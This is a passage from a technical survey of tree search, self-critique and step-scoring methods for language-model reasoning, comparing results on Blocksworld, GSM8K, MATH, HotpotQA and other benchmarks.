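| Self-evaluation | Probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked if the step is correct | GSM8K, PrOntoQA |
| Task heuristic | Number of goal conditions that the predicted state meets | Blocksworld |

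For example, if seven of ten sampled answers to a sub-question match, the agreement is 0.7. On GSM8K, the self-evaluation question is whether the sub-question is useful, and the program combines the two rewards as a weighted geometric mean, r₁^α · r₂^(1−α). With α = 0.5, rewards of 0.9 and 0.4 give 0.6. A step that scores very low on either reward gets a low combined reward.

On Blocksworld, action likelihood is a good guide only when the goal is a few steps away. The task heuristic adds a very large reward once the predicted state meets every goal condition, to ensure that the program selects that plan.

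### Results with the models of 2023

The first Blocksworld test had 201 problems with at most five blocks. Of these, 30 needed two steps, 57 needed four and 114 needed six. RAP ran on LLaMA-33B, a 33-billion-parameter model from Meta.

| Method | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, one chain of thought | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| LLaMA-33B, any of 10 chains correct | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
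| GPT-4, one chain of thought | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| LLaMA-33B with RAP, 10 iterations | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.26 |
| LLaMA-33B with RAP, 20 iterations | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.42 |

Over all 201 problems, RAP with 20 iterations solves about 64% and GPT-4 about 48%. Nearly all of the lead comes from the shorter problems. On the 114 six-step problems, the two differ by only about two problems. GPT-4 had a single attempt at each problem, so the result shows that search can make up for a weaker model, but not that it does so with little computation.

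Hao and colleagues then ran ten iterations with a larger model, Llama-2 70B, on the full set of 602 problems, holding back a few as examples for the prompt. In the easier setting, the examples needed the same number of steps as the problem being solved, which reveals the length of the solution. In the harder setting, they drew the examples at random from the whole set.

| Setting and method | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 | All |
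|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier, chain of thought | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Easier, RAP | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Harder, chain of thought | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| Harder, RAP | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0.51 |

The harder setting is the more realistic one, and there RAP solved few problems that needed ten steps or more.

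On GSM8K, LLaMA-33B scored 29.4% with one chain of thought, 46.8% with a vote over ten chains and 48.6% with ten iterations of RAP. Combining the answers from all ten iterations raised RAP's score to 51.6%. On 500 PrOntoQA questions, RAP scored 94.2%, against 89.8% for a vote over 20 chains. A model can guess these true-or-false answers correctly, so the share of questions with a fully correct proof is more informative. That share rose from 64.8% with a single chain to 78.8% with RAP.

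### How much help came from outside the model

Hao and colleagues credited part of RAP's Blocksworld result to the predicted states, which they said let it recognise legal moves. But on this task, a program generated the legal moves from the rules of the domain and the current block positions, and the model only helped to rank them. The chain-of-thought plans were not restricted to legal moves.

The program also compared each predicted state with the goal. An appendix shows what happened when the team removed parts of the reward:

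| Rewards in use | Success on Blocksworld |
|---|---|
| Likelihood, goal comparison and self-evaluation | 0.91 |
| Likelihood and goal comparison (as in the main test) | 0.88 |
| Likelihood only | 0.46 |
| Goal comparison only | 0.21 |
| Self-evaluation only | 0.14 |
| None | 0.02 |

The 0.88 equals the main score on four-step problems, so these are probably the same problems. Success fell by nearly half without the goal comparison, which both signals partial progress and identifies a finished plan. Identifying a finished plan would not have been enough by itself, because LLaMA-33B solved only 7% of the four-step problems even when a problem counted as solved if any of ten chains was correct.

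The contribution of the legal moves is harder to determine. They were not sufficient, because the search solved 2% with legal moves and no reward. But the team did not test a version in which the model had to propose its own moves, so we don't know how far the score would have dropped. I think the other two tasks are the fairest measure of the search itself, because they had neither kind of help. On those tasks, the search beat voting by between four and five percentage points.

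RAP also used more compute to achieve that gain, because one iteration takes many more model calls than one chain. *Deliberate Reasoning in Language Models as Structure-Aware Planning* (2024), which proposes a rival method, compared RAP with voting over chains on GSM8K, using the newer LLaMA3-8B. A vote over 32 chains scored 87.3%, while RAP scored 86.2% with 3.6 times the compute.

### Writing the search program once

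In *Thought of Search*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024) object to the whole design. They judge search methods by two classical properties: *soundness*, which means returning only valid solutions, and *completeness*, which means finding a solution whenever one exists. RAP has neither, because the model can predict a wrong state and the search stops after a fixed number of iterations.

It also requires many model calls. By their count, T iterations of depth L with b children per state take L·T + b·L·T calls. With T = 10, b = 5 and L = 16, the length of the longest plan in the set, that makes 960 calls per problem and about 482,000 for 502 Blocksworld problems. Those problems have only 103,505 distinct states between them, and the search would generate almost four times that number, so it would keep returning to the same ones.

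An alternative proposal is to have the model write two short Python functions. One lists the states that can follow a given state, and the other tests whether a state meets the goal. An ordinary breadth-first search then uses these functions to look for a solution, without calling the model.

| | Calls to the model, RAP (estimate) | Calls to the model, Thought of Search | Solved by Thought of Search |
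|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 502 problems | 482,000 | 3.8 | 100% |
| PrOntoQA, 4,000 questions | 1,440,000 | 2.6 | 100% |

The figures in the second column are averages over five attempts to get working code from GPT-4. The search itself took under ten seconds for all 502 Blocksworld problems and found the shortest plans because it was breadth-first.

The RAP figures are a worst case, since they assume that every rollout is as long as the longest plan, but the gap is so wide that this hardly matters. A more serious reply is that planning with code suits only narrow domains, whereas RAP also handles open-ended problems, as Hao and colleagues had already argued. The crosswords from Tree of Thoughts support this. To solve them with code, Katz and colleagues had to supply ten possible answers for each clue, including the correct one, which removed the hard part of the task. For Blocksworld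 and PrOntoQA, however, I see no good answer to the objection, because the rules are short and exact, and a model that can state them once does not need to apply them half a million times.

Thought of Search also needed a person to read the code and point out mistakes. *Automating Thought of Search* (Cao, Katz and colleagues, 2026) replaced that person with automatic tests. One test checks the code against known examples of goals and non-goals, others look for impossible or missing next states, and the program sends any failure back to the model. On Blocksworld, GPT-4o needed the minimum of two calls, and all of its programs solved every test problem. Several weaker models wrote an "unstack" action that did not check whether the hand was empty, so a block already in the hand vanished. A model that simulates each move can make the same mistake, but in code one correction fixes it for every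 later problem. People still have to supply the tests and the format of a state, and passing the tests does not prove the code correct.

### Pairing a model with an external checker

In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) used the model to propose plans but left all judgement of correctness to external checkers. The model writes a complete plan, and the checkers examine it. If a checker finds a fault, the program adds the criticism to the prompt and asks for another plan. Any plan the system returns is valid, provided the checkers are sound.

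Their first evidence against relying on the model alone came from a renaming test. "Mystery Blocksworld" keeps the same rules but replaces the names of the actions and relations with misleading words. With one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 solved 34.3% of 600 ordinary problems and 4.3% of the renamed ones. Renaming does not affect a conventional planning program, so they concluded that the model was recalling plans rather than working them out.

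The second was that models judge plans badly. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 55 out of 100 on Blocksworld when it checked and revised its own plans. This was only slightly better than without feedback, and worse than with an exact checker, mostly because GPT-4 accepted wrong plans as correct. With feedback from the exact checker VAL, success on Blocksworld rose to 82% within 15 rounds. On Mystery Blocksworld it reached only about 10%, since rejecting bad plans does not ensure that the model will produce a good one.

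Katz and colleagues reply that the proposal does not explain where sound checkers come from when nobody has formalised the problem. They add that a program able to verify each step could often generate the steps as well, which would make the repeated calls unnecessary. Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a conventional planner, where one exists, can use orders of magnitude less computation, but they answer that many real plans have no single solver. A travel plan, for example, has to meet a budget and several looser requirements, and writing a separate checker for each is easier than writing one planner for all of them. Models can help write those checkers, with people reviewing the result. This division of labour seems right to me, and it does not depend on the stronger claim in their title, which has not held up well.

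### Block stacking with reasoning models

*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024), from the group that proposed the checker, found that OpenAI's o1-preview, the first reasoning model, solved 97.8% of the 600 ordinary problems without any outside search. It solved 52.8% of the Mystery problems and 37.3% when random strings replaced the names. On 110 longer problems, with 6 to 20 blocks and at least 20 steps, it solved only 23.6%, but adding an external checker raised that to 98.2%. When the goal was impossible, the model recognized this in only 27% of cases and wrote a full, necessarily wrong plan in 54%.

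Those weaknesses have since shrunk. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models without tools on 45 new Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. The planner in the last row, Scorpion Maidu, won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition and had 30 minutes per problem.

| Solver | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
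|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34 | 31 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 29 | 29 |

Across all eight planning domains in the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 problems and the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 234. The planner used one processor core and often needed only seconds, while the models ran on clusters of graphics processors. The renaming test is also somewhat less informative than it was, partly because Gemini 3.1 Pro often recognized disguised Blocksworld problems from their structure.

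It is less clear that these scores measure search. Every Blocksworld problem can be solved by putting all the blocks on the table, then building the goal stacks from the bottom up. This takes at most four actions per block and no exploration, and Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini often did it. The long problems test whether a model can keep track of hundreds of blocks without making a mistake, which models in 2023 could not do with five.

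Finding the shortest plan is a stricter test. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) built problems whose minimum number of actions follows from a formula: two for every block that covers a goal block, and two for each goal block after the first. Three goal blocks with two, one and three blocks above them need 2 × 6 + 2 × 2 = 16 actions. In the test that increased the number of goal blocks, Gemini 3 Pro solved about 58% of the problems and found the shortest plan for 21%. When each tower held two goal blocks, it still solved about 58%, but found the shortest plan for only 10%. The paper nevertheless describes the model as following the minimum almost perfectly, with over 100 goal blocks in some problems. The conventional planners did worse, failing or producing poorer plans at around 25 goal blocks, but they had only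 60 seconds per problem.

### Making the tree search cheaper

MCTS remains useful where no one can write the rules down as code, but the computation it requires is the main obstacle there. Wei and colleagues list 20 to 50 rollouts as typical for agents that use it. They consider it most worthwhile when a program can reliably check the final answer, because errors in the reward otherwise mislead the search.

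The search can save computation by running fewer iterations on poor branches. Some later methods add the model's probability for a step to the selection rule, so the search tries likely steps first. The survey *Toward Efficient Agents* (2026) lists others that prune by cost. ToolChain* replaces MCTS with A* search and learns which branches have too high a cost to pursue, and CATS includes cost in its pruning. QLASS trains a separate critic to guide the search.

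Shortening or dropping the rollouts also reduces computation. The structure-aware planner that outperformed RAP on GSM8K does this and scored 92.6% with two-thirds of RAP's computation. Its model had extra training, however, so the result is not due to search alone. Without the planning step, the same trained model scored 80.1% with a fortieth of the computation. Language Agent Tree Search instead uses more computation per iteration because it adds written self-critique ("Tree search with written self-criticism: Language Agent Tree Search"). Developers can also run the search during training and teach the model with the solutions the search finds, so that answering each question does not require a search ("Tree search with exact checking: rStar-Math and AlphaProof").

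## Tree search with written self-criticism: Language Agent Tree Search

When a branch fails in Monte Carlo tree search, the program lowers the values of the states along it to steer the search elsewhere, but the next prompt contains nothing about why the branch failed. Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models*, had the model write down what went wrong and added that note to the prompts for later branches. Their method, LATS, builds on two simpler methods that each follow a single path.

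In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had one model write an answer, criticise it and rewrite it, for up to four rounds. Each rewriting prompt includes the earlier drafts and critiques. On a task where GPT-4 had to fit up to 30 given concepts into a sentence, its score rose from 15% to 45%. On school mathematics, its score rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. The critiques were the weak point in mathematics, where ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases.

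In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), the model writes a lesson after a failed attempt, then starts the whole task again with that lesson in its prompt. The prompt keeps the latest one to three lessons. In one simulated household task, the model had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It took a mug from desk 1, looked for the lamp on desk 2 and failed. It then wrote that it should go to desk 1 first, where the lamp was, and succeeded on the next attempt.

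### How a failure reaches other branches

A state in LATS contains the task, the actions so far and what the environment returned after each one. The environment may be a search tool, a program that runs code or a shopping website. RAP had the model predict the result of each action, whereas LATS carries out the action and records the real result. The search has the same phases as RAP's, usually with five proposed actions per state. The final reward of each attempt is averaged into the value of every state on its path. LATS also adds a phase after each failed attempt, in which the model reads the attempt and writes a reflection that names the errors and suggests a better approach.

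The reflection then goes into the prompts of both the generator and the evaluator, so a lesson from one branch can change which actions the model proposes in another branch and how it scores them.

The value of a new state s combines two numbers:

V(s) = λ · LM(s) + (1 − λ) · SC(s)

LM(s) is the score the model gives the state after receiving the environment's response. SC(s) measures how often the model sampled the action that led to the state, on the assumption that an action sampled repeatedly is more likely to be right. Suppose the model scores a state at 0.7 and three of five samples proposed the action that led there, so SC(s) is 0.6. With λ = 0.5, the value is 0.65. If the attempt then fails with a reward of 0, the average drops to 0.325. Zhou and colleagues used λ = 0.5 for question answering and 0.8 for programming and shopping. On the Game of 24, adding SC(s) raised success from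 40% to 44%, a gain of only two puzzles out of 50.

### What the environment revealed

The main tests used GPT-3.5, and the baseline was ReAct, a prompting method in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting.

| Task | Feedback during the search | One ReAct attempt | Reflexion | LATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, 100 questions | Wikipedia text, and whether the answer is right | 32% | 51% | 63% |
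| HumanEval, 164 programming problems | Results of tests that the model wrote | 56.9% | 68.1% | 83.8% |
| WebShop, 50 shopping requests | Web pages, and a score for the purchase | 28% | 35% | 38% |

HotpotQA questions require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. In this experiment, the environment revealed whether each submitted answer was correct, and the search stopped at the first correct one, with up to 50 attempts. Someone asking a real question would not have this feedback, so they could not expect LATS's 63% accuracy. The comparison between methods is still useful because the others had the same feedback. ReAct reached 42% when it was scored on the best of 250 independent attempts at each question. LATS scored 62% without access to Wikipedia, almost the same as with it.

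Zhou and colleagues also removed parts of the method on HotpotQA:

| Version | Correct |
|---|---|
| Full LATS | 63% |
| Without written reflections | 58% |
| Depth-first search instead of MCTS | 42% |
| Without the model's score for each state | 37% |

The written reflections contributed least, adding five solved questions out of 100, which could easily be chance. The model's score added 26 points, too large a gain to be chance. The search also used many tokens, about 173,000 for each question it solved. RAP used slightly more, and Tree of Thoughts used about 210,000.

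On HumanEval, the model wrote four to six tests of its own for each problem, since the official tests were not used during the search. LATS ran each candidate solution on these tests and used the share it passed as the reward. After eight iterations of five candidates, it submitted the one with the highest value. With GPT-4, LATS scored 92.7%, compared with 91.0% for Reflexion, which follows a single path, and 80.1% for a single attempt. The gap between LATS and Reflexion is about three problems. Models soon reached similar scores without a search. Anthropic reported 92.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024.

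Running the code gives outside feedback, but that feedback is only as reliable as the tests. Shinn and colleagues found that programs that passed GPT-4's own tests failed the official ones 1.4% of the time on HumanEval and 16.3% of the time on MBPP, another set of short Python problems. On MBPP, Reflexion lowered GPT-4's score from 80.1% to 77.1% because it stopped revising wrong programs that had passed bad tests.

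WebShop is a simulated shop with over a million products. The environment scores a purchase by how many of the customer's requirements it meets, and a purchase succeeds if it meets all of them. LATS raised the average score from 53.8 to 75.9, but the success rate rose much less, so LATS often found a product that was close but not right. The Reflexion figure probably comes from a different set of requests, since 35% of 50 is not a whole number. Both teams found that reflections on this task were often too generic to help.

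LATS could make up to 30 attempts per request, and a real shop would charge for every attempt that included a purchase. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs an environment in which the agent can return to an earlier state. Returning is easy with text or code, but many real-world actions are impossible to undo.

### Trees of complete answers

On HumanEval, each node in the LATS tree was a whole program. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues applied this design to mathematics in *Accessing GPT-4 level Mathematical Olympiad Solutions via Monte Carlo Tree Self-refine* (2024). In their tree, each node is a complete answer, and each edge is a critique followed by a rewrite.

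When each node in the tree is a complete answer rather than a partial solution, a child is an alternative to its parent instead of a next step, and the search looks for one good node instead of a good path. A rewrite can change the first line of a solution, so nodes below an early mistake can still correct it. The program needs no rollout because every node is already finished. However, each new node requires a full critique and a full answer, and a score for the whole answer does not show which step is wrong.

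In Monte Carlo self-refine, the model scores each answer several times from −100 to 100. The program cuts any score above 95, because the model tends to be generous, and combines the rest as

Q(a) = ½ · (lowest score + average score)

Scores of 80, 60 and 40 have an average of 60 and a minimum of 40, so Q is 50. If the best rewrite of that answer has a Q of 70, the program raises the original answer's Q to the midpoint, 60. A mediocre answer therefore stays attractive if it leads to good rewrites.

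LLaMA-3 8B solved 24.4% of the 5,000 problems in the MATH benchmark with one chain, 35.7% after one rewrite, and 58.2% after eight iterations of the search. The experiment did not include a vote over independent chains, so it does not separate the benefit of critiques from that of more attempts.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *LLaMA-Berry*. They also replaced the model's scores with judgements from a separate 2-billion-parameter model, which they trained to pick the better of two solutions. The program uses these pairwise results to rank the answers and converts each rank to a score, so the second-best of five gets 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. It combines this score with the answer's results against its neighbours in the tree.

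| Method, LLaMA-3-8B | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Vote over 128 chains | 84.7% | 33.8% |
| Tree of Thoughts, 32 rollouts | 69.1% | 13.6% |
| RAP, 32 rollouts | 80.6% | 18.8% |
| LLaMA-Berry, 16 rollouts and a vote | 88.1% | 39.6% |

The trained scorer seems to account for most of the gain. In a test with the newer LLaMA-3.1-8B, 16 rounds of ordinary self-refinement scored 78.2% on GSM8K. A tree in which the model judged itself scored 81.4%, and a tree with the trained scorer scored 96.1%. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition, the three methods solved two, two and eight problems, respectively.

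The size of that gain is uncertain because these figures use a more generous measure than a vote. By the same measure, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 92.4% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. It scored 30.4% in one attempt, and OpenAI's o1 scored 78.0%. The 92.4% score suggests that the measure counts correct answers the system would not have picked. On AIME 2024, o1 scored 83.3% without an outside search program, compared with 26.7% for LLaMA-Berry.

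### Merging branches

Neither kind of tree can combine two good branches. In *Graph of Thoughts* (2023), Besta, Blach and colleagues allowed a reasoning step to have several parents. To sort a long list of numbers, the program splits it, has the model sort each piece, and merges the pieces. Compared with Tree of Thoughts, the method improved sorting quality by 62% and cut the cost by more than 31%.

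In *Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation* (Saha, Levy and colleagues, 2023), the model decides how to split the task. To compare two answers, it first lists criteria, then judges the answers on each criterion separately and merges the verdicts. This raised agreement with human judges by up to 26%. Merging works well when the parts are independent, as they are here. It would not help in the Game of 24, where two half-finished solutions use the same numbers and cannot be combined into a complete one.

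### Starting again or revising

A search over complete answers has to decide when to stop revising an answer and generate a new one. Standard MCTS decides this with a fixed number of children per node, often five. Misaki, Inoue and colleagues at the Japanese company Sakana AI argue in *Wider or Deeper?* (2025) that a fixed limit wastes the variety a model can produce, since every call can return a new answer. Their method, AB-MCTS, lets the search choose at each node between generating a new answer and revising an existing one.

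The program estimates a probability distribution for the score each option would bring. It draws one random score from each distribution and takes the option with the highest draw, a rule called *Thompson sampling*. In one version, the distribution is a Beta distribution with both parameters starting at 0.5. The program adds each score r to the first parameter and 1 − r to the second. Suppose three new answers passed 80%, 0% and 20% of the tests, and two revisions passed 90% and 70%:

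| Option | Parameters | Average |
|---|---|---|
| New answer | 1.5 and 2.5 | 0.375 |
| Revision | 2.1 and 0.9 | 0.70 |

The program will usually revise here, but sometimes the draw for a new answer will be higher. If the next revisions score badly, the average score for revisions will fall and the program will generate new answers more often.

Misaki and colleagues tested AB-MCTS on competitive programming problems, using the public example tests to score solutions during the search and hidden tests to measure the final result. With GPT-4o and 128 calls per problem, all versions of AB-MCTS solved more problems than either independent sampling or standard MCTS. With DeepSeek-V3, the methods performed about equally at small budgets, and AB-MCTS had a clear advantage only above 64 calls. On three machine-learning competitions, AB-MCTS mostly beat independent sampling, although one version did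 slightly worse on one of them.

The budgets were equal in calls, but a revision uses more tokens than a fresh attempt because its prompt includes the earlier answers and their test results. The method also needs a reliable score for every answer, which Misaki and colleagues name as its main limitation.

### Validators and debating experts

Other systems add a separate check to a tree search over partial solutions. In *Improving LLM Reasoning with Multi-Agent Tree-of-Thought Validator Agent*, Haji, Tabar and colleagues (2024) ran several Tree of Thoughts searches in parallel. A validator, itself a prompted model, accepts or rejects each finished chain, and the system counts only the answers from accepted chains in a vote. If no answer wins a majority, the system runs the searches again with the validator's comments.

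| Model, 500 GSM8K questions | Direct answer | Tree of Thoughts | With validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60.0% | 75.4% | 84.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.2% | 91.6% | 92.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.0% | 92.8% | 94.8% |

The gain almost disappears with GPT-4o mini, where the full system answers five more questions correctly than a direct prompt. One tree with that model used about 10,600 tokens per question, compared with 341 for a chain of thought, and the full system runs several trees. It is also unclear how much of GPT-3.5's improvement came from the validator, because there is no comparison with a plain vote over chains of thought.

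In *Mixture-of-Trees* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a small trained network picks up to four of twelve "expert" trees, which differ in their prompts and models. The experts first check a baseline answer that takes little compute to produce, and the program returns it if their weighted vote is in favour. Otherwise each expert solves the problem. They debate only if their answers conflict, reading one another's solutions and revising their own for two rounds before a final vote.

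On AIME 2024, this system scored 40.0% with GPT-4o mini as the base model, compared with 13.3% for Tree of Thoughts and 10.3% for a vote over chains. The comparison favours the new system because its experts on hard problems included the larger GPT-4o, and because the team ran the experiments at temperature zero, where repeated chains are nearly identical and voting adds little. Every version in the team's component test included debate, so the test does not show what debate contributed. Choosing experts and stopping early cut calls per HotpotQA question from 98 to 20, while accuracy dropped only from 82.8% to 81.1%.

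### Revising without outside feedback

Most of these methods rely on the model to find its own mistakes. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models can do this without any outside sign that an answer is wrong. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer and answered again, for two rounds. The tests included CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

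| Model | GSM8K, first answer | GSM8K, after two reviews | CommonSenseQA, first answer | CommonSenseQA, after two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 74.7% | 75.8% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 89.0% | 82.0% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% | 90.0% | 84.0% | 83.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0% | 36.5% | 64.0% | 36.5% |

Accuracy fell in every case. The team also tried other review prompts on GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2, and none of them raised accuracy above that of the first answer. The reason is easy to see with a little arithmetic. If a share p of first answers is right, and the review spoils a share d of those and repairs a share c of the wrong ones, the new accuracy is

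p(1 − d) + (1 − p)c

Reviewing raises accuracy only if c, the share of wrong answers it repairs, is more than p / (1 − p) times d, the share of right answers it spoils, where p is the accuracy before review. At GPT-4's accuracy of 95.5%, that factor is about 21, so a review that spoils 1% of the right answers must repair more than about 21% of the wrong ones to raise accuracy.

Earlier studies avoided this problem by using the true answers to stop revision once the model was right, which makes d zero. Under that rule, GPT-4 improved to 97.5% on GSM8K. LATS had the same advantage on HotpotQA, where the model reflected only on answers that the environment had marked wrong.

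Huang and colleagues also found that the first prompt in Self-Refine's sentence-writing task did not state clearly enough that the sentence had to include every concept. This requirement became clear only in the feedback. With a clearer first prompt, ChatGPT scored 81.8% before self-correction and 75.1% after it.

An experiment in Reflexion supports the objection but also shows when written criticism is useful. On 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% in one attempt. It solved 52% with reflections but no tests, 60% with tests but no reflections, and 68% with both. The tests detected errors, and the reflections helped the model work out what to change. Each eight-point difference is four problems, so these results are only suggestive.

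Tree search partly addresses the concern Huang and colleagues raised, because it keeps the old answer alongside the revised one. A bad revision then does harm only if the evaluator prefers it. But the difficulty becomes judging answers rather than revising them, and the LLaMA-Berry results suggest that a small model judging its own answers gains little from tree search.

The models in Huang's tests date from 2023, and newer evidence is mixed. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the chains of thought of open-weight models and let the models continue. The models, including those with no special training for long reasoning, often corrected the errors, sometimes explicitly and sometimes without comment. Silver and colleagues conclude that training for reasoning strengthens an ability that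 ordinary models already have.

That ability is limited in small models. The model that Liao and colleagues tested usually failed to recover from a false number, and the models that Agrawal and colleagues tested improved only with a stronger checker. Neither experiment used a frontier model or repeated Huang's test, in which a model reviews a single finished answer. The results support using a separate or stronger evaluator when the model is small, but they are not good evidence that current frontier models still lose accuracy when they revise.

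## Step scoring and beam search on competition mathematics

Small models gain little from judging their own work, so several teams trained separate models to score it. Most of these teams tested on MATH, a benchmark of 12,500 high-school competition problems in five levels of difficulty. MATH suits the study of search because a program can check the final answer but not the written steps. The search therefore needs a learned scorer while it runs, but researchers can still measure whether its final answer is right.

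### Step labels from people

For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had a version of GPT-4 write solutions with one step per line. People labelled each step as positive (correct and useful), neutral (valid but ambiguous or no help) or negative (wrong or unreasonable), stopping at the first negative step. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The team moved most of the MATH test problems into this training set and kept 500 for testing, a set that later papers call MATH-500.

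To make good use of the labellers' time, the team mostly showed them solutions that had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current scorer. The scorer must have misjudged at least one step in each of these solutions. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions this way had about the same effect as using 2.6 times as much data.

The scorer, a *process reward model* (PRM), was GPT-4 with further training. After each step it predicted the label, and the probability of a positive label was the step's score. Choosing from 1,860 solutions per problem, the PRM picked a correct one for 78.2% of the 500 problems. At every number of samples, it beat both a majority vote and an *outcome reward model*, which is trained only on whether the final answer is right. On 234 newer exam questions, with 100 samples each, the PRM scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for the vote.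 The PRM only ranked finished solutions, so these tests involved no tree search.

Lightman and colleagues also expected step labels to have a safety benefit. A model rewarded only for right answers may learn to reach them by bad reasoning, while a model trained with step labels is rewarded for reasoning that people have approved. They did not train a generator with their scorer, so they did not test this prediction.

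### Step labels from rollouts

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced the human labellers with rollouts. A model completes the solution several times from a given step, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. The *soft* label is the share of rollouts that end correctly. The *hard* label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. Here is an invented example with eight rollouts per step:

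| Step | Correct rollouts | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sets up the equation | 6 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2. Simplifies it | 7 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 3. Makes a sign error | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 4. Builds on the error | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The soft label drops at the sign error, but the hard label misses it because one rollout happened to end correctly. More rollouts make such misses more likely. If each rollout from a wrong step has a 5% chance of reaching the right answer, the hard label marks the step as correct 19% of the time with four rollouts and 56% of the time with sixteen. Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they labelled 160 steps by hand. The hard labels were 86% accurate with four rollouts and less accurate with more. They still trained on hard labels, which were simpler to use, and found that soft labels made no substantial difference to the scorer.

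When LLaMA2-70B, an open model from 2023, generated 256 solutions per MATH-500 problem, a majority vote scored 39.4%, an outcome model 40.4% and the step scorer 44.5%. On the same generator, the step scorer also did better than a step scorer trained on PRM800K's human labels. The team attributed this advantage to a dataset four times as large and to training solutions more like those the scorer had to judge.

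A step scorer can lose its advantage over majority voting when its generator improves. With the original Mistral-7B as generator, the scorer reached 37.3% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 35.1% for voting. After reinforcement learning improved the generator, the same scorer reached 41.1%, compared with 42.3% for voting. Combining the two gave 43.5%, so the scores still held some useful information.

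Human labels record whether a step is correct, while rollout labels estimate whether a particular model will reach the right answer from that step. Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute* describes the step score as this kind of estimate. A correct step gets a low rollout label if the model cannot build on it, and a flawed step gets a high one if the model tends to reach the right answer anyway. This weakens the safety argument for step scoring when the labels come from rollouts.

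*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, found that scorers trained on noisy rollout labels did worse than those trained on human labels or on another model's judgements. The team then kept only the solutions where the rollouts and a judging model agreed on the location of the error. Although this left only about 40% of the 860,000 solutions, a scorer trained on them was much better at locating errors. In best-of-n selection, the different versions of the scorer performed almost the same, so a good best-of-n result is weak evidence that a scorer judges individual steps well.

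### From step scores to one answer

To compare whole solutions, a program has to combine their step scores. The usual choices are the product, the minimum and the last score, and they can disagree, as with these invented solutions:

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75, 0.80 | **0.60** | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 | 0.52 | **0.85** | 0.85 |
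| C | 0.95, 0.55, 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.55 | **0.95** |

The product estimates the chance that every step is right, but it favours short solutions such as A. Lightman and colleagues found little difference between the product (78.2%) and the minimum (77.6%). The last score worked best in the experiment described next, which used labels from rollouts. A rollout score at the final step already estimates how likely the whole solution is to be right, so multiplying it by earlier estimates counts the same uncertainty more than once.

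A program can also add up the scores of all solutions that give the same answer:

ŷ = arg max over y of Σᵢ rᵢ · 1[yᵢ = y]

where rᵢ is the score of solution i and yᵢ its answer. Three solutions that answer 12, with scores of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, total 1.2 and beat a single solution that answers 15 with a score of 0.9. Plain best-of-n would return 15.

### Beam search against best-of-n

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested whether it is better to use step scores during the search or only at the end. The generator was PaLM 2-S*, a Google model from 2023, and the test set was MATH-500. They first tried a scorer trained on PRM800K, but its errors were easy to exploit even with best-of-n, probably because PaLM 2's solutions are written differently from the GPT-4 solutions in that dataset. So they trained another scorer on PaLM 2's own solutions, with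 soft labels from 16 rollouts per step.

The problems were sorted into five equal groups by how often the generator solved each one in 2,048 attempts. These groups predicted the benefit of extra computation better than MATH's own difficulty levels did.

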